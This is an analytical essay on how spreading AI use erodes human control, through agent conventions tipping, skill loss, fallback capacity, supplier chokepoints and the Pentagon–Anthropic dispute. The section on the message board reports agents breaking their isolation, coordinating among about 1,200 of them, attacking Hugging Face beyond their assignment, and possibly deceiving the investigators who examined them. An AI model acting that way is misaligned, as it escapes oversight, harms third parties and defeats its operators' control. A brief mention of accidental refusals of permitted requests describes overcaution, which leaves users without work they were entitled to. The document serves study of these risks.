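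The researchers then let a group settle on one letter and introduced agents that always used the other. If there were too few of these committed agents, the group ended up with a mix of both letters. Once their share reached a critical level, everyone else switched.

The critical share of committed agents ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In a group of 48, 2% is a single agent. Llama 3.1 groups gave up the less favoured letter without any committed agents. An experiment with people found a critical share of about 25%, so an operator who assumed that AI agents would behave like people could greatly overestimate or underestimate the share needed.

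*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found similar variety among twelve models. For seven of them, it could estimate how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. Two needed 20% and five needed 30% or more, all outside the human range of 21% to 25%. In two other models, no committed minority of any size tested could overturn the convention, and in two more no convention formed.

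The tipping point may be sharper in larger groups. *Indirect tipping* (2026) covers groups of 100 to 10,000 agents and found that the outcome became more predictable as the group grew. With the same number of committed agents, a small trial might tip in some runs and not in others, while a large deployment would nearly always end the same way.

These studies also measure the critical share differently. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines it as the smallest share that overturns the convention in half of 200 runs. For most of their models, Ashery and colleagues tested what share was enough to overturn it within 30 rounds. A smaller share might be enough over more rounds, so a measured critical share is a poor safety limit for agents that run for months.

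One criticism of the original experiment is that language models may have read about naming games and simply reproduce the known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the aim was to see how groups of models behave in a standard experiment, and that the groups developed biases that single agents lacked. This is reasonable, since memorised papers would not easily explain a preference for M over Q after two failures. Still, agents that recognise a familiar game may behave differently when they have to agree on something unfamiliar. The agents also lose nothing by switching letters, and an agent that would lose money by adopting a new convention might hold out much longer.

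Other effects of interaction build up without any tipping point. Hammond and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each rewrite whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite reduced that share by only about 6% of its previous value, a loss that an editor comparing consecutive versions might well accept. A delivery instruction that passes through eight companies' agents could lose accuracy in the same way.

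### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, agents with far wider abilities began to cooperate without permission during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files.

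On 11 July some of the agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By that afternoon about 700 agents had joined, the vast majority of those using the board at the time. This was less than three days after the first message, so a supervisor who reviewed the agents' activity once a week could have learned of the episode only after it was over.

Part of the growth in this apparent cascade occurred because OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, which gave the board new recruits. OpenAI had also unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, so they faced the same difficulty and might have looked for similar ways out independently.

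However, there is good evidence that the agents influenced one another. One agent sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. Agents also joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment.

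We can't calculate how persuasive the board was, because the analysis includes only agents that used it, and we don't know how many others saw the messages and stayed away. Activity dropped on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended, so the drop is not evidence that the agents lost interest. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended at once.

The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the material. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they made heavy use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them but were not confident that they would have caught it if it had. The count of messages is probably sound, but judgements about the agents' reasons deserve more caution. The incident shows that unwanted behaviour can spread among agents within days. However, it was a single case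 in a test of hacking skills, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen among agents that schedule trucks.

### Different models, delays and human approval

Using different models is an obvious precaution. In the pricing simulation above, the only program that kept prices high did so against a copy of itself. Hammond and colleagues also recommend diversity because agents built on the same model are likely to share weaknesses and could therefore fail at the same time. But an organisation that runs several models has to test, secure and maintain all of them, and probably has to use some that are worse than the best one available.

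A mix of models may not spread influence evenly, either. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) combined models from seven families in naming games and found that the stronger model's convention prevailed. Larger models kept more consistently to whatever they had seen most often, and the others adopted it. A group of ports that used one powerful model and several weaker ones could therefore all come to follow the powerful model's conventions.

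Delays restore the time to react that automation removes. In the petrol example, suppose that a station could change its price only once every twelve hours. A rival that cut its price just after such a change would keep the extra customers for longer than the eight hours it needs, so undercutting would be profitable again. The same rule would also make stations slower to pass on a fall in the wholesale price. It would have to apply to everyone, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to faster ones.

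Financial exchanges already use trading pauses. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. A temporary halt in trading was part of the response, and later studies concluded that fast trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar measures for other critical systems, such as forcing agents to stop or return to an earlier strategy when their behaviour leaves a set range. Investors can usually wait a few minutes to sell a share, but a grid operator has to keep balancing supply and demand during a pause, and so needs another way to run the grid.

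Human approval takes the most time. Checking each of the 70,000 messages and files on the OpenAI agents' board for 30 seconds would take one person about 580 hours, or more than fourteen working weeks. Requiring approval only for unusual steps, such as contacting an outside organisation unrelated to the task, takes much less time. That requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, provided the agents could not bypass the check as they bypassed their isolation.

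Requiring a manager to approve each price would help less with petrol. The manager would see that a rival had cut its price, find the proposal to match it sensible, and have no reason to refuse. The harm comes from what both stations do over many months, and neither manager is responsible for monitoring that.

Testing the systems together could catch such patterns. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities run pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it, and look for programs that punish every price cut. Ashery and colleagues want developers to test for bias in groups of agents as well as in single agents. Such tests would need access to competitors' software, which the competitors may be unwilling to share. They would also have to run long enough for the programs to learn, which took about a year in Germany. A supplier that updates its software every month would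 replace the tested version many times during a test that long.

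## How the ability to go back is lost

Stopping an automated system helps only if somebody can do its work in the meantime. A port can lose this fallback capacity in several ways, often without anyone deciding to give it up.

A port can lose the ability to go back to manual planning by not replacing staff who leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has twelve planners when it buys an AI planning tool and needs six to cover every shift by hand. If 15% of the remaining planners leave each year, about six are left after four years and about five after the next. The decline is gradual, but in the fifth year the port can no longer plan round the clock without the tool. A manager who sees the wage bill shrink a little every year may not notice that this has happened.

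The planners who stay may get worse at planning, because they now mostly watch a screen. Written instructions go out of date, and a single new quay can make a manual useless. The most lasting change is often that the work itself becomes harder, even for a planner as good as her predecessors, because the port has sold the spare hours between ships.

As in the earlier hospital example, the director keeps the formal authority to switch the tool off, but using it becomes more disruptive over time. Switching the tool off may delay a few ships in the first year but close the port in the tenth. Unlike in adoption hysteresis, the port could be unable to stop using the tool even if all its partners were happy to go back to the telephone.

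### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people's skill and their use of AI affect each other. Human capability $H$ runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full competence). Delegation $D$ is the share of tasks that people hand to the AI, and $K$ is the AI's capability on the same scale as theirs. Skill changes according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha\,(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

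The first term is learning, at a pace set by $\alpha$. The factor $H+\varepsilon$ reflects that people learn faster when they already know something, and the small number $\varepsilon$ lets them start from nothing. The factor $1-H$ slows learning near mastery, and $1-D$ means people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. The second term is forgetting. People lose skill at a pace set by $\beta$, in proportion to how much they have and how much they delegate.

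If everyone is alike, delegation changes according to

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\,\bigl[\gamma\,(K-H) + \delta D\bigr]$$

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. The term $\delta D$ represents social pressure, which grows as others delegate more. The factor $D(1-D)$ slows change when $D$ is near 0 or 1, as in the logistic curve.

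The model has two stable states when $K$ is below 1. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing. In the other, they delegate everything and have no skill left. A saddle point, which is an unstable equilibrium, lies between them. People who have slightly more skill and delegate slightly less than at this point move towards full skill, while those who have less skill and delegate more move towards dependence. The decline reinforces itself, like the disempowerment spirals discussed earlier, because losing skill gives people another reason to delegate.

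A better AI moves the saddle point closer to full skill. With the paper's baseline rates ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.03$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$), the saddle point lies at a skill of about 0.77 and a delegation of 0.27 when $K = 0.5$. When $K = 0.9$, it lies at a skill of about 0.96 and a delegation of 0.06, which leaves very little room to delegate safely. At $K = 1$, it reaches the skilled state, which then stops being stable.

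Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some randomness in who delegates and how fast skills change. The AI failed in 5% of the steps. Each person began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. The table gives their average skill at the end.

| AI capability $K$ | Final human capability $H$ |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
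| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

An improvement in the AI from just under 0.80 to 0.90 therefore wipes out most of the group's skill. Human capability falls most steeply near $K = 0.85$, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. The drop is abrupt as $K$ increases, but it need not happen quickly. Even people who delegate everything lose only about 3% of their remaining skill per step, so they take about 23 steps to lose half of it. A step has no fixed length in the model, so it could be a week or a year.

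The dependent state is also easier to leave than Park and colleagues suggest. They estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 steps to regain half of full competence after the AI was gone, and they write of centuries of practice. But that estimate assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the very beginning. In their equation it speeds up as skill returns, and solving the equation with the same rates gives about 92 steps. (In another part of the paper they report a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same value of $\varepsilon$.)

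The second equation describes the main reason people stay dependent. As long as the AI is available and better than they are, they keep delegating and get no practice. If the AI vanished, they would relearn, though perhaps far too slowly to help the ships waiting outside the port. Real organisations could do worse than the equation implies if nobody who knew the work is left to teach it.

### How much weight the threshold can bear

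The threshold near 0.85 comes from the simulation, not from the two equations. Park and colleagues calculate that a group that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates 2% of its tasks stays close to full skill for every value of $K$ below 1. So the outcome depends on where the group starts as well as on how good the AI is.

Park and colleagues explain the simulated threshold by chance, which pushes some people across the dividing line. But the two equations lead to a collapse even without chance. When they are solved from the simulation's starting point with the baseline rates, skill already collapses at $K = 0.80$. The simulated group still has more than half its skill at 0.85, so something else in the simulation must be holding skill up. It could be the AI failures, or a setting for the range of tasks AI can do, which the printed equations leave out. Park and colleagues varied the settings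 and found a threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92 each time, so its existence in the simulation seems fairly robust. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

Placing real AI systems on this scale is even harder. Park and colleagues divide an AI's score by an expert's on four tests: a broad multiple-choice quiz, a set of short programming problems, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. The average ratio was 0.57 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, both from March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By this measure, AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago.

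But a critic has argued that GPT-4 did worse on the bar exam than OpenAI reported, and that correction alone lowers its average to 0.83, back under the threshold. Exam results are also weak evidence of how well a model can do a particular job. A model can pass the bar without knowing which bollards will hold a large tanker. And a manager decides whether to delegate based on the price, the supplier's reputation and last month's results, which $K$ doesn't include.

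The main empirical test uses PISA, an international mathematics test for fifteen-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet use as a proxy for delegation. The equation fits well with only three adjustable parameters, but this is weak support for the threshold. Pupils with internet access do not necessarily delegate their algebra, and the test does not use the second equation.

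Many other things affect school scores, including changes in teaching, changes in who goes to school, and Covid-19. Park and colleagues point out that the average in richer countries was already falling before the pandemic, from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018. But it then fell to 472 by 2022, so 17 of the 28 lost points date from the one interval that includes the school closures.

### Doctors, pupils and pilots without their tools

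Park and colleagues also set the forgetting rate $\beta$ separately for several fields, fitting each to one measured decline. A model with one free parameter can always match one measurement, so the agreement does not test the equations. The studies that supplied the measurements are more informative, and not all of them are about forgetting.

The best-known evidence comes from Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a retrospective study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists who examine the bowel with a camera. The four centres where they worked had introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma,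 a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

That result is worrying because a missed adenoma can be fatal. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors may have used the AI for the cases that looked most promising.

A newer trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before the AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

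| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than at the start. Three of the experienced doctors did worse than before and three did better, about what one would expect from chance.

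Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps relying on the AI made the Polish doctors less watchful, and the effect would have worn off once they stopped using it. They would then have lost a habit of attention rather than a skill. This would be good news for a port, because habits should return faster than knowledge.

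The Norwegian trial can't rule out a smaller loss. Its figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors estimated polyp size by eye. The last phase also lasted months, so the average could have hidden a dip in the first weeks. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) gives a hint of the opposite effect, reporting that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though it studied only six endoscopists.

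For education, Park and colleagues rely on a field experiment that Hamsa Bastani and others ran with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. In four 90-minute sessions, some pupils practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books. Those with unrestricted access did well while practising but scored 17% lower than the pupils with books on an exam without AI. Pupils who were given hints showed no such drop.

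This was a randomised experiment, so it is better evidence of cause than either study of endoscopists. But the pupils were learning the material for the first time, so Park and colleagues are wrong to read the 17% as a rate of forgetting. The experiment is relevant to a later stage, when the experienced planners have retired and their successors have only ever worked with the tool. Successors who copy its answers may never learn the skill.

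The evidence on pilots is the most relevant to infrastructure, because airline pilots have spent decades supervising automation that they must sometimes take over from immediately. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' handling of the controls was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

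Other research gives less reason to think that pilots keep their hand-flying skills. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 pilots fly an approach by hand and found that long-haul pilots, who land much less often, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. Park and colleagues cite this work as evidence that motor skills last, although Haslbeck and Hoermann claim in their title that automation erodes them. Both studies tested pilots only once, so neither measured how much any individual's skills had declined.

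They also report that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of awareness, and infer from this that pilots had lost about 38% of their capability over twenty years. But a failure rate depends on where the examiner sets the pass mark. If most pilots had been only just above it, a tiny loss of skill could have made 38% of them fail.

These studies make it likely that some skills, especially judgement about what to do next, weaken when people stop using them. They don't identify a threshold. To find one, researchers would have to compare people whose AI tools differ in quality, or take the tools away after different periods of use and see who recovers their skills.

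### Berlin, 1 August 1914

An organisation can also lose the ability to go back while its people are at their most skilled. In 1914 the German army had probably the best military railway planners in Europe. According to *Mobilization-3-Planning*, they had scheduled 20,800 trains to the minute for the first twenty days of a war, to carry about two million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of supplies. Officers renewed the plans every year, and each new version took effect on 1 April. Secrecy was so strict that in each corps one staff officer had to do much of the work alone.

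For years Germany had two war plans. One sent most of the army west against France, and the other, the Great Eastern Deployment, sent it against Russia. In 1913 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, cancelled the eastern plan, and from that April the only remaining plan put seven of Germany's eight armies in the west. As 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) explains, this meant Germany could not fight Russia without first attacking France.

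Moltke's reasons for this cut are easy to understand. The army was growing fast, each change took an enormous amount of work, and he expected to have to fight both countries anyway. Germany's political leaders had approved the military planning and, according to 1914-1918-online, voluntarily submitted to the soldiers' authority, so he did not take the decision from them by stealth.

The consequence of the cut became clear sixteen months later. According to HistoryNet, the German ambassador in London mistakenly reported on 1 August 1914 that Britain would guarantee French neutrality. Kaiser Wilhelm II, who had just signed the order to mobilise, told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible because "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". He said the existing arrangements had taken a year to make, and that without them the Kaiser would have a disorganised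 crowd of armed men with no supplies.

The Kaiser had as much formal authority as ever, and he could still halt the army. He ordered the troops who were about to enter Luxembourg to wait, and they did until London cleared up the misunderstanding that night. But if Moltke was right, he could not send the army elsewhere without more disruption than he could accept. This is a clear example of hysteresis, because restoring the eastern plan would have taken about a year of work, although dropping it had taken only one decision.

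Hermann von Staab, who ran the army's railway department, disagreed with Moltke. He learned of the conversation only after the war, took it as an insult to his staff, and published a book in 1925 to prove that the railways could have moved the armies east. According to HistoryNet, he claimed that they could have moved four armies, about a million men, in ten days. According to Weapons and Warfare, he claimed that they could have moved four of the seven western armies by 15 August, leaving the other three to face France.

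Moltke and Staab may both have been right, because they were answering different questions. The Kaiser had asked for the whole army, and Staab offered a little over half of it. Staab was also defending his department's reputation, eleven years later, with a timetable that was never used. Besides transport, the soldiers would have needed food, billets and ammunition where they arrived. But Moltke apparently never asked his railway chief before giving his answer. HistoryNet adds that the department practised rerouting trains every year, and suggests that a careful eastern plan was still available. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the cancellation of 1913, although old drafts may have survived.

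We don't know whether the Kaiser had lost the option or only believed his general's claim that he had. It made no difference to his decision that night. A port director whose staff insist that manual planning is impossible is in the same position unless she can check.

In *War by train timetable*, Ham recounts the historian A. J. P. Taylor's argument that railway timetables "imposed" the First World War on Europe's statesmen, who could not stop the process once the first trains were rolling. If Taylor was right, this was an example of control passing from people to a system they had built.

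Most of the evidence is against so strong a claim. Ham himself notes that stopping the trains would have been difficult but technically possible. The historian Holger Herwig, in a chapter reposted on *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), objects that no government deciding on war in 1914 mentioned being forced into it by a timetable. Civilian leaders considered the alternatives and chose war, and the deployment plans took over only afterwards. *War by timetable?* (Stevenson, 1999) turns Taylor's phrase into a question and places the timetables within a longer railway race between the powers. On that view, the timetables were weapons that governments had paid for, so it is odd to treat them as an outside force that trapped those governments.

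The timetables did not make Germany go to war, but once its leaders had decided to fight, the missing timetable limited which war they could choose. These objections do not rule that out, because Herwig's argument concerns the decision to go to war, and the Kaiser asked his question after that decision.

### Practice, drills and plans that stay current

The obvious remedy is to make people keep doing some of the work themselves. Park and colleagues simulated this with $K$ at 0.90, requiring everyone to do a fixed share of tasks without AI.

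| Compulsory practice | Final human capability $H$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Practice on one working day in five thus leaves people with 92% more skill than no practice, but still with less than a third of full competence. Park and colleagues set 0.5 as the level at which a group could cope without its AI, and reaching it in the simulation takes practice on two days in five. These figures depend on the same settings as the threshold, so the direction of the effect is much more credible than its size, and nobody should copy the figures into a regulation.

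In the simulation, people keep more skill when the AI sometimes fails, because the failures give them practice. Skill ends at 0.13 if the AI never fails and at 0.35 if it fails a quarter of the time. A drill gives the same practice at less risk, because a manager can schedule it for a quiet day.

Since 2013 the US aviation regulator has advised, but not required, airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. Flying by hand in these conditions mainly exercises their handling of the aircraft. If Casner's results hold more widely, pilots have more need to practise working out where they are and what to do next. The equivalent for berth planners would be to rebuild a schedule after a crane breaks down in a busy week, since planning an ordinary day would teach them little.

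Port planners can practise without delaying ships if they draw up the day's plan by hand while the AI tool runs the port, then compare the two plans. This would keep their judgement in use and might also reveal the tool's mistakes. It would not show whether the cranes still accept orders from a person, or whether the port can cope at the pace of manual planning. To learn that, the port has to switch the tool off from time to time. A hospital would need to be more careful, because a live drill there could harm patients.

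The German case suggests that an organisation should also decide which alternatives it wants to keep and test each of them. Staab's department rehearsed rerouting its trains every year, which would have kept the railway staff in practice. But after April 1913 the army had no current plan for going east, and the Kaiser needed one as well as staff who could run the western plan. For a port, the alternatives might include planning by hand, running at half capacity, and diverting ships to a neighbour. Each plan needs an owner and a renewal date, and a senior official should have to sign before anyone lets one lapse.

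Keeping enough staff and running drills costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. As with compulsory delays, a rule would have to cover every port, or competing ports would tend to cut back their drills. It would also have to set a minimum number of staff, because drills can't replace planners who have already left. Neighbouring ports could save money by sharing a reserve team, on the assumption that their tools will rarely fail together. This is reasonable if each port has its own system, but if they had all bought the same one and lost it on the same day, the team would be far too small.

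## When a supplier can withdraw the service

Ports that buy the same planning tool could all lose it on the same day if its supplier decided to stop serving them, even if the tool still worked. This would delay as many ships as an accidental outage, but someone who can cause and end an outage on purpose can ask for something in return for restoring the service.

### Power that nobody has used yet

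*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies how states gain this kind of power from global networks. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". Interdependence here means that people in different countries rely on the same networks, not that two networks keep each other running.

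As many such networks grow, a few hubs gain far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell. The state can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging system for banks. US officials searched its records for terrorist payments after September 11. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from Europe and the United States.

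According to Farrell and Newman, a state can withdraw a service only if it has legal authority over the hub that provides it and suitable institutions at home. A company that owns the hub may be able to withdraw the service without either.

A user's weakness can grow for years while the contract stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a logistics agency runs $n$ tasks on one supplier's AI. Approving a substitute takes 30 days, and moving each task to it then takes one of the agency's four teams five days. The replacement time in days is

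$$T_r = 30 + \frac{5n}{4}$$

That is 40 days for 8 tasks and 180 days for 120. Let $T_w$ be the withdrawal time, the number of days between the agency learning that it will lose the service and losing it. If the agency's fallback capacity can carry it for $B$ days, it can afford to refuse the supplier's demands as long as

$$T_r - T_w \le B$$

With no warning and 60 days of fallback, the limit is 24 tasks. Nothing visible happens when somebody adds the twenty-fifth. The agency finds out only when the supplier raises its price, or the supplier's government objects to one of the agency's customers. A guaranteed 90 days' notice would raise the limit to 96 tasks. (The formula is a little too strict, since a sensible agency would move its most urgent tasks first.)

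### Starlink over Kherson, and four years later

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Its users need only a small dish, or terminal, so it works where an army has destroyed the cables. Ukraine's forces came to depend on it soon after Russia's invasion in 2022. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) explains that private donations and a contract with a US aid agency supported the service at first. Ukraine therefore relied on terms that others had largely arranged.

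In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive of September 2022. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) carries the report, which cites three people familiar with the order. They said Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, in southern Ukraine. Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. RBC-Ukraine adds that the cut probably reached Russian-held territory too.

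Drones and artillery lost the connection they relied on, and a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav suffered, according to Brovko in *Reuters*. Ukrainian forces still retook the city of Kherson on 11 November, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*.

SpaceX called the Reuters account inaccurate without specifying the errors. The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear how long the reported cut lasted. People also confuse the cut with Musk's refusal, around the same time, to provide coverage for a Ukrainian strike on Russia's fleet near Crimea. A biography first described that refusal as a shutdown, but its author later corrected himself, saying the service there had never been on. Refusing to extend a service and cutting it off mid-battle both exploit a chokepoint, but only the cutoff takes away something soldiers already rely on.

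In early 2026 SpaceX withdrew Starlink service from Russian forces, which had acquired terminals through intermediaries and had begun to mount them on attack drones. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help in late January. SpaceX first restricted fast-moving terminals, such as those on drones. In the first days of February it began connecting only those terminals in Ukraine that were on the Ukrainian government's approved list.

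Ukrainian officials said within days that Russian units had lost communications and halted some assaults. The news agency AFP, using data from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, calculated that Ukraine regained about 200 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest gain since mid-2023. The institute thought the counterattacks were probably exploiting the cut. A Russian deputy defence minister said the cut had not affected Russian drone operations. Russia was also restricting Telegram, a messaging app its own soldiers used, so losing Starlink was probably not the only cause of the confusion. Given the timing, the cut likely had some effect, but nobody can say how much of the ground Ukraine would have regained without it.

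The two cuts also differed in precision. In 2022 SpaceX reportedly switched off service in certain areas, which would have affected anyone using it there. In 2026 it could tell the two armies' terminals apart along the same front because Ukraine had registered its own. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time reportedly lost service as well. Surveillance made exclusion much more useful in this case, although Farrell and Newman treat them as separate powers.

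### Six months to leave Anthropic

In the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, the customer ended the service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department had its own version, Claude Gov, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

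On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* points out that the supply chain risk label usually goes to foreign adversaries. The second threat treated Claude as essential, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

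Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, while telling the company to keep serving his department for up to six months.

Several civilian agencies had no phase-out in practice. The General Services Administration, which buys for the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day, and the federal personnel office blocked it. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department did not tell staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" until three days after the president's order.

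The military moved more slowly. A memorandum of 5 March gave it 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Claude. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was still testing replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the transition was about 90% complete and that he expected it to finish that month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven, a military data and command platform, had switched "months ago". In the meantime, US forces had used Claude in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

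The courts split because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about adversaries who sabotage military systems. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

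The second law covers "any person", not just adversaries, and applies when someone may "manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its function. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Hegseth's use of it by two votes to one. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic openly manipulates its product in this way by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives do not matter under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as saying that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

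Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, but the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*.

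The break is also only partial. Asked on 20 November whether the department still used Claude, Michael ruled out only war, supply chain work and anything Anthropic refuses to do. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering vetted cybersecurity teams across the US public sector a model that finds software flaws.

### Who should decide what a military model may do

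Both sides agree that the military should run its own operations, but they disagree about whether a company may decide in advance that its product is unfit for some of them. The acting attorney general, quoted by MeriTalk, said military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

 MeriTalk also quotes his demand for "full access" to any model inside sensitive military systems.

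The practical argument for the government is that a military that builds its plans around a model needs to know the model will work when it is needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of something the mission depends on. Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted the department to call in real time for permission to depart from one of the two limits. Such a call could delay a commander's response during a missile attack.

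Anthropic bases its case on its knowledge of its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, "all lawful uses" permits too much. The company said that its limits covered broad areas of use and gave it no say over particular operations. It also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

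Some of the disagreement is factual. In March Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, no one rebutted the evidence that it cannot. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, Anthropic cannot reach it or read the department's prompts, and any new model has to pass the department's tests first. The appeals court was persuaded by the fear that Anthropic might build unwelcome refusals into Claude's design. This is plausible, since in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, apparently by accident, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Tests should catch an outright refusal, but they could miss a subtle weakness that appears only in rare conditions.

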